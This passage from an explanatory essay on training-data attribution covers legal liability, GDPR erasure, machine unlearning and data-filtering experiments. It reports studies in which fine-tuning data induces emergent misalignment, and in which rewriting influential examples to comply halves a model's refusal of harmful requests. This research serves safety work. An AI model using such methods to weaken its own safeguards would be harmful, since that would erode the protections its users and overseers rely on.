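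This argument is weaker when a saboteur planted the advice, since the developer is also partly a victim. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had screened its data and tested its model with reasonable care might owe nothing. If it had been careless, joint and several liability would let the man recover everything from the developer without waiting for anyone to find the planted documents. The developer could then pursue the saboteur.

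Tracing is more useful for prevention, because wrongly discarding an innocent conversation loses the developer only one training example, which is much less serious than a court wrongly blaming the person who wrote it. Kowal and colleagues tested prevention on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on the whole English part raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that the simplest method rated safest, the model still scored 67 for instructions and only 0.8 for "evil".

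Tracing can also help with claims between companies, which are more likely to have the models, records and money for experiments. Suppose a health company fine-tunes another firm's model on a dataset bought from a third, and then compensates the injured man. It can check whether the original model gave the same advice, then repeat the fine-tuning without the purchased data. Neither comparison requires an attribution score. Scores could help later if several contractors contributed to the dataset and the supplier wanted to find out whose work was bad. The companies could agree on the method and tests in advance in their contract.

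Such experiments may still show that two companies were causes. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, the insecure code made the Qwen model somewhat malicious but had no such effect on Llama. If the health company had used Qwen, the data supplier could correctly argue that its dataset was harmless in another model, and Qwen's developer that its model was harmless without the dataset. Both would be but-for causes, so how much each should pay would depend on their contracts or on a judge's view of who had been more careless.

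## Can attribution find the data to remove?

A woman who described her illness on a public forum may ask an AI company to delete her posts from its training data. The company knows what to remove, although it may struggle to find every copy. A company that wants its chatbot to stop telling people with diabetes to skip insulin has a harder task, because it must first work out which data led to this advice. Attribution could in principle help in both cases, by predicting how the model would behave without the woman's posts or by finding the source of the bad advice.

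### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw their consent or the organisation had no lawful basis for using the data. This right has exceptions, including some for research and for legal obligations. The regulation doesn't mention trained models, so lawyers disagree about whether a company must also change a model that learned from the data.

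Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to prompts and outputs but not to the model itself. Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, took a stricter view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident.

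This test concerns what people can extract from a model, not what influenced it. The woman's posts could have changed many parameters slightly even if no one can recover a word of them. And a phone number that appears on fifty web pages may be easy to extract even if deleting any one page would change nothing. An attribution score therefore can't show whether a model is anonymous.

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to running it, so the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the breach makes later use unlawful. A different company that deploys such a model should first check how the developer obtained the data.

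Velli (2024) notes that people can request erasure when a company has processed their data unlawfully. Regulators can also act themselves. In a summary of the opinion, the lawyer Odia Kagan lists their options as a fine, a temporary limit on processing, deletion of some or all of the dataset, and deletion of the model. Regulators should weigh how serious the breach is, the risk to the people affected, the amount of data, and whether the remedy is feasible, including whether the company could retrain. These factors would make it hard to justify an order to destroy a large model over one woman's forum posts.

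Keeping data out is much easier than removing its effects later. In July 2026 the EDPB issued draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for public consultation. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the draft would require developers to publish detailed privacy notices and give people a way to opt out before collection.

### American orders to delete models

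The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models as well as data. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete customers' pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to delete algorithms built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to similar terms over a system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

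Algorithmic disgorgement requires a company to give up a model trained on unlawful data, however little that data contributed, so it needs no attribution. It is a strong deterrent, and it was reasonable for Everalbum, whose customers' photographs were central to the product. But for a language model trained on millions of sources, it would resemble making Doyle Paroline pay for the conduct of thousands of strangers. The narrower settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but let it keep Claude.

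### Retraining without the data

The most reliable way to remove data is to delete it from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but doing it for every request would be too expensive. A developer could save up requests and retrain periodically, but legal deadlines are short. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

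In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, an exact method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Within each part, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. To delete an item, the developer returns to the copy saved just before the item's slice was added and continues training without the item. The other 19 models don't need to change because they were never trained on it.

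One request therefore affects at most 5% of the training, but this benefit disappears as requests build up. If the items are scattered at random, 20 requests would on average affect 64% of the parts, and 100 requests would affect more than 99%. Putting all of one person's data in the same part would help, but only if the developer knows whose data is whose.

Each of the 20 models also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model. A developer has to adopt the method before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that nobody can convert a finished model, such as the largest Llama 3, into one trained in separable parts.

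### Approximating the retrained model

Other methods start with the finished model and try to change it into the one that retraining would have produced. They use the same calculation as attribution methods, but the developer changes the parameters instead of only predicting how they would change.

For the model that predicts the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12, the influence function gave 4.5 as the prediction without the 12, instead of the correct value of 4. A better version uses the curvature of the loss on only the three remaining numbers. At the original prediction of 6, the gradients of their losses are 4, 2 and 0, which average 2, and the curvature is 1. Dividing the average gradient by the curvature gives a step of 2, which lowers the prediction to exactly 4.

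In most models some error would remain, and it could reveal something about the deleted item. Chuan Guo and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by adding random noise during training, so that both unlearning and retraining produce a range of possible models. Their method, certified removal, guarantees that for any set of possible models:

e^(−ε) ≤ (chance that unlearning produces one of them) ÷ (chance that retraining does) ≤ e^ε

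If ε is 0.1, the two chances differ by at most about 10.5%. But the proof applies only when the loss has a single lowest point, and the losses of large neural networks don't meet this condition.

In 2024, Kristian Georgiev and colleagues introduced a different way to use attribution, called datamodel matching. It uses attribution scores to predict what a model retrained without the unwanted data would output for a range of inputs, then fine-tunes the existing model until its outputs match those predictions. The developer doesn't have to calculate the new parameters directly. But the result can be no better than the predictions, and good predictions may themselves require training many models. That computation is easier to justify if the same scores can be used for many deletion requests.

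| Method | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The listed items played no part in training the new model | Whether the list was complete |
| Training in separable parts | The same | The same |
| Certified removal | The model is statistically close to a retrained one | Whether the proof's assumptions hold |
| Datamodel matching | Outputs resemble a retrained model's in tests | Outputs that nobody tested |
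| Output filters or training to refuse | Tests find fewer unwanted outputs | Whether the data still influences the model |

### Deleted data can reappear

Even perfect removal controls only what the model is trained on, not what it generates. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* separates removal, which eliminates the effect of chosen training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely, and neither guarantees the other. A model retrained without a particular phone number might still generate it, because it learned the format from thousands of others. If a user supplies someone's address and age, the model might also correctly guess that person's illness from what it learned about similar people, even if the person's own data was never in the training set.

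Copyright has the same problem. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the images included holiday photographs from places such as Disney World. A developer could delete those photographs too, and then pictures of other cartoon mice, but would lose a lot of lawful material.

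The boundary is no clearer for personal data. If a man asks a company to delete pictures of himself, the company has to decide whether that includes family photographs and street scenes in which he walks past. A regulator who orders "removal" without answering such questions leaves the decision to the company, which may delete too little or too much.

Suppression may sometimes be enough to satisfy the law. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in Europe, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. A filter can similarly suppress certain outputs of a model. But it may have to store the name it blocks, which is awkward if the person wanted the company to delete it.

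Retraining can also mislead a court about copying. If a developer retrains a model without a plaintiff's picture and the new model still produces something similar, that may be because the remaining data includes copies or imitations of the picture. If the output changes, the change may be due to chance.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

A company trying to stop bad insulin advice does not know which training items to delete, so it might rank them by their influence on the advice, remove the highest-ranked and retrain. This has worked in some experiments. *DATE-LM* used the method to make false answers about cheese less common, and Kowal and colleagues used it to reduce malicious behaviour learned from a dataset with equal numbers of good and bad examples. In both cases, researchers had put a distinct source of the behaviour into the data.

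In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 post, Rosser and Lee looked instead at habits that a model picks up in ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant on about 25,000 examples. They then chose seven habits, including using bold type, giving both sides of an argument, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

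They ranked the examples for each habit with several methods, including EK-FAC, a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal signals) and another AI model acting as a judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Refusal was the only habit that clearly fell more after targeted removal than after random removal.

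Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model use the phrase "your feelings are valid" any less often. Only about 50 examples, or 0.2%, combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", so the removal could have included them all. Rosser and Lee also stripped the formatting marks from all the training examples, but the share of answers containing bold type did not fall.

Removing the examples that a probe had picked out made the model mention ethical frameworks less, but this doesn't show that the probe found the right examples. The model also behaved like the original on every other habit tested, so the fine-tuning seems to have barely worked. If the researchers had tested only for mentions of ethical frameworks, they might have credited the probe.

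They also tested whether their methods could find bad data that was known to be present. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| How the researchers chose what to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
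| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal signals | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge did almost as well as someone who knew the answers, so useless rankings can't fully explain the failures on ordinary habits. EK-FAC left fewer risky examples than the method based on changes in internal signals, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Either some risky examples matter much more than others, or chance played a large part. Either way, the number of bad examples a method finds is a poor guide to what removal will achieve.

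Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the habits before fine-tuning. Its earlier training included instructions and worked reasoning, and fine-tuning may only have brought out an assistant-like character that it had already acquired. Two results support this. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, although it did not increase refusal. Removing data also worked somewhat better on a version of the model that had skipped the later part of its original training.

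The explanation is plausible but unproven. The experiment only roughly imitated real fine-tuning. It raised the share of the model's answers that passed a basic test of usefulness from 14.5% to 49%, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. Some of the measured habits may therefore just reflect whether the model answered the question at all.

### Rewriting examples instead

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether influence scores pick the wrong examples or whether deletion is the wrong thing to do with them. They studied one useful behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted those examples, counted them twice, or kept the users' questions and replaced the answers.

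Deletion and double counting had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting worked in both directions. The 7-billion-parameter model initially declined 47% of unanswerable questions. That share rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote random examples, and to 60% or 63% when they rewrote examples from one end or the other of the influence ranking.

Tests of whether the model refused harmful requests showed a similar contrast. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the original score was 0.841. The influence column uses examples that supposedly encouraged refusal.

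| What the researchers did to the examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted them twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrote them to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrote them to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse did less damage than deleting random examples, and counting them twice in training made the model slightly less safe. Rewriting them so that the responses complied with the requests halved the model's safety score.

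The influence formula helps explain the difference. Deleting an example removes its effect on the parameters, g. Rewriting it also adds a new effect, g′, so the total change is g′ − g. If the original answer had little to do with refusal, deleting it barely changes refusal, but a new answer can shift the parameters strongly in the chosen direction.

The success of rewriting therefore doesn't prove that the original examples caused the behaviour. Rewriting random examples also produced about half of the fall from 0.841 to 0.416. The scores seem to identify where new training has the most effect, which is useful to a developer repairing a model but little help to a court deciding blame. Rewriting is no substitute for erasure either, because the company would still train on the person's question.

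Rewriting the influential examples as refusals also had the side effect of making the model worse at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its score on XSTest, which tests this, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

### Indirect evidence

Grammar is useful for studying why a behaviour survives data removal, because linguists can say exactly which sentences contain a construction. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier work that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The models still learned the construction, with the help of related ones. Text that lacks a pattern but helps a model learn it is called indirect evidence.

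Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence scores to look for it. They trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they:

1. ranked every training sentence by how much it strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones;
2. set aside the sentences that contained the pattern itself;
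3. removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data;
4. retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested the new model on fresh pairs of sentences.

One pattern involves choosing between "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the right kind of pronoun but no distracting clause like "who left Victoria". The influential sentences generally shared part of the pattern's structure. For the patterns that allowed a comparison, these sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

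Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that merely shared words with the test lowered accuracy less. Removal may have worked because this experiment, unlike the fine-tuning ones, covered all of the models' training data.

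A median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern. Deleting only those sentences would therefore leave most of the influential ones in place. Five patterns were common enough for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 sentences containing them, and this lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose these sentences at random and many others containing the patterns remained.

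Some of the "indirect" evidence is also more direct than it sounds. One pattern requires "this sketch" rather than "this sketches", and the influential sentences included one with "those products". That sentence counted as indirect only because "products" was not among the nouns the filter matched. Nobody checked by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

Models don't always generalise this way. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment with invented words in which models learned from direct examples but not indirect ones. So a developer who deletes the obvious text can't assume either that the behaviour will end or that related text will preserve it.

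Removing the evidence for one pattern mostly affected that pattern, with a median drop of 11.4 points there and 0.3 on any other. But the average drop was 2.2 points on patterns of the same grammatical type, compared with 0.4 on the rest, so it is harder to remove one ability without damaging another when the two are closely related.

### How much is enough?

An accurate ranking may still be useless for removal if too many examples teach the same thing. If 1,000 examples each have an independent 1% chance of teaching a model some habit, the chance that it learns the habit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. After the developer removes 100 of them, it is still 99.99%. The developer would have to remove 931 to bring it down to 50%.

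Attribution can rank training examples even when none of them matters much. Scores for single examples don't show how the remaining data would make up for a large removal, and a ranking of fine-tuning data can't include a source from earlier training. To find out whether any of these problems applies, a developer has to retrain the model without the top-ranked examples, compare the result with a random removal of the same size, and test the abilities it wants the model to keep.

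Removing a whole subject before training avoids the need to find the specific documents responsible for a behaviour. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological risks out of models' original training data. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work, then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. The models learned some of the material but still did noticeably worse on a test of dangerous knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic reported similar results but that OpenAI's were negative, and calls for more open research to explain the difference.

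This kind of filter selects text by subject and needs no influence scores. It suits knowledge that most users don't need. Medical advice is a much worse candidate. Removing everything about insulin might stop the model from telling people to skip doses, but it would also remove what the model needs to explain why they shouldn't.
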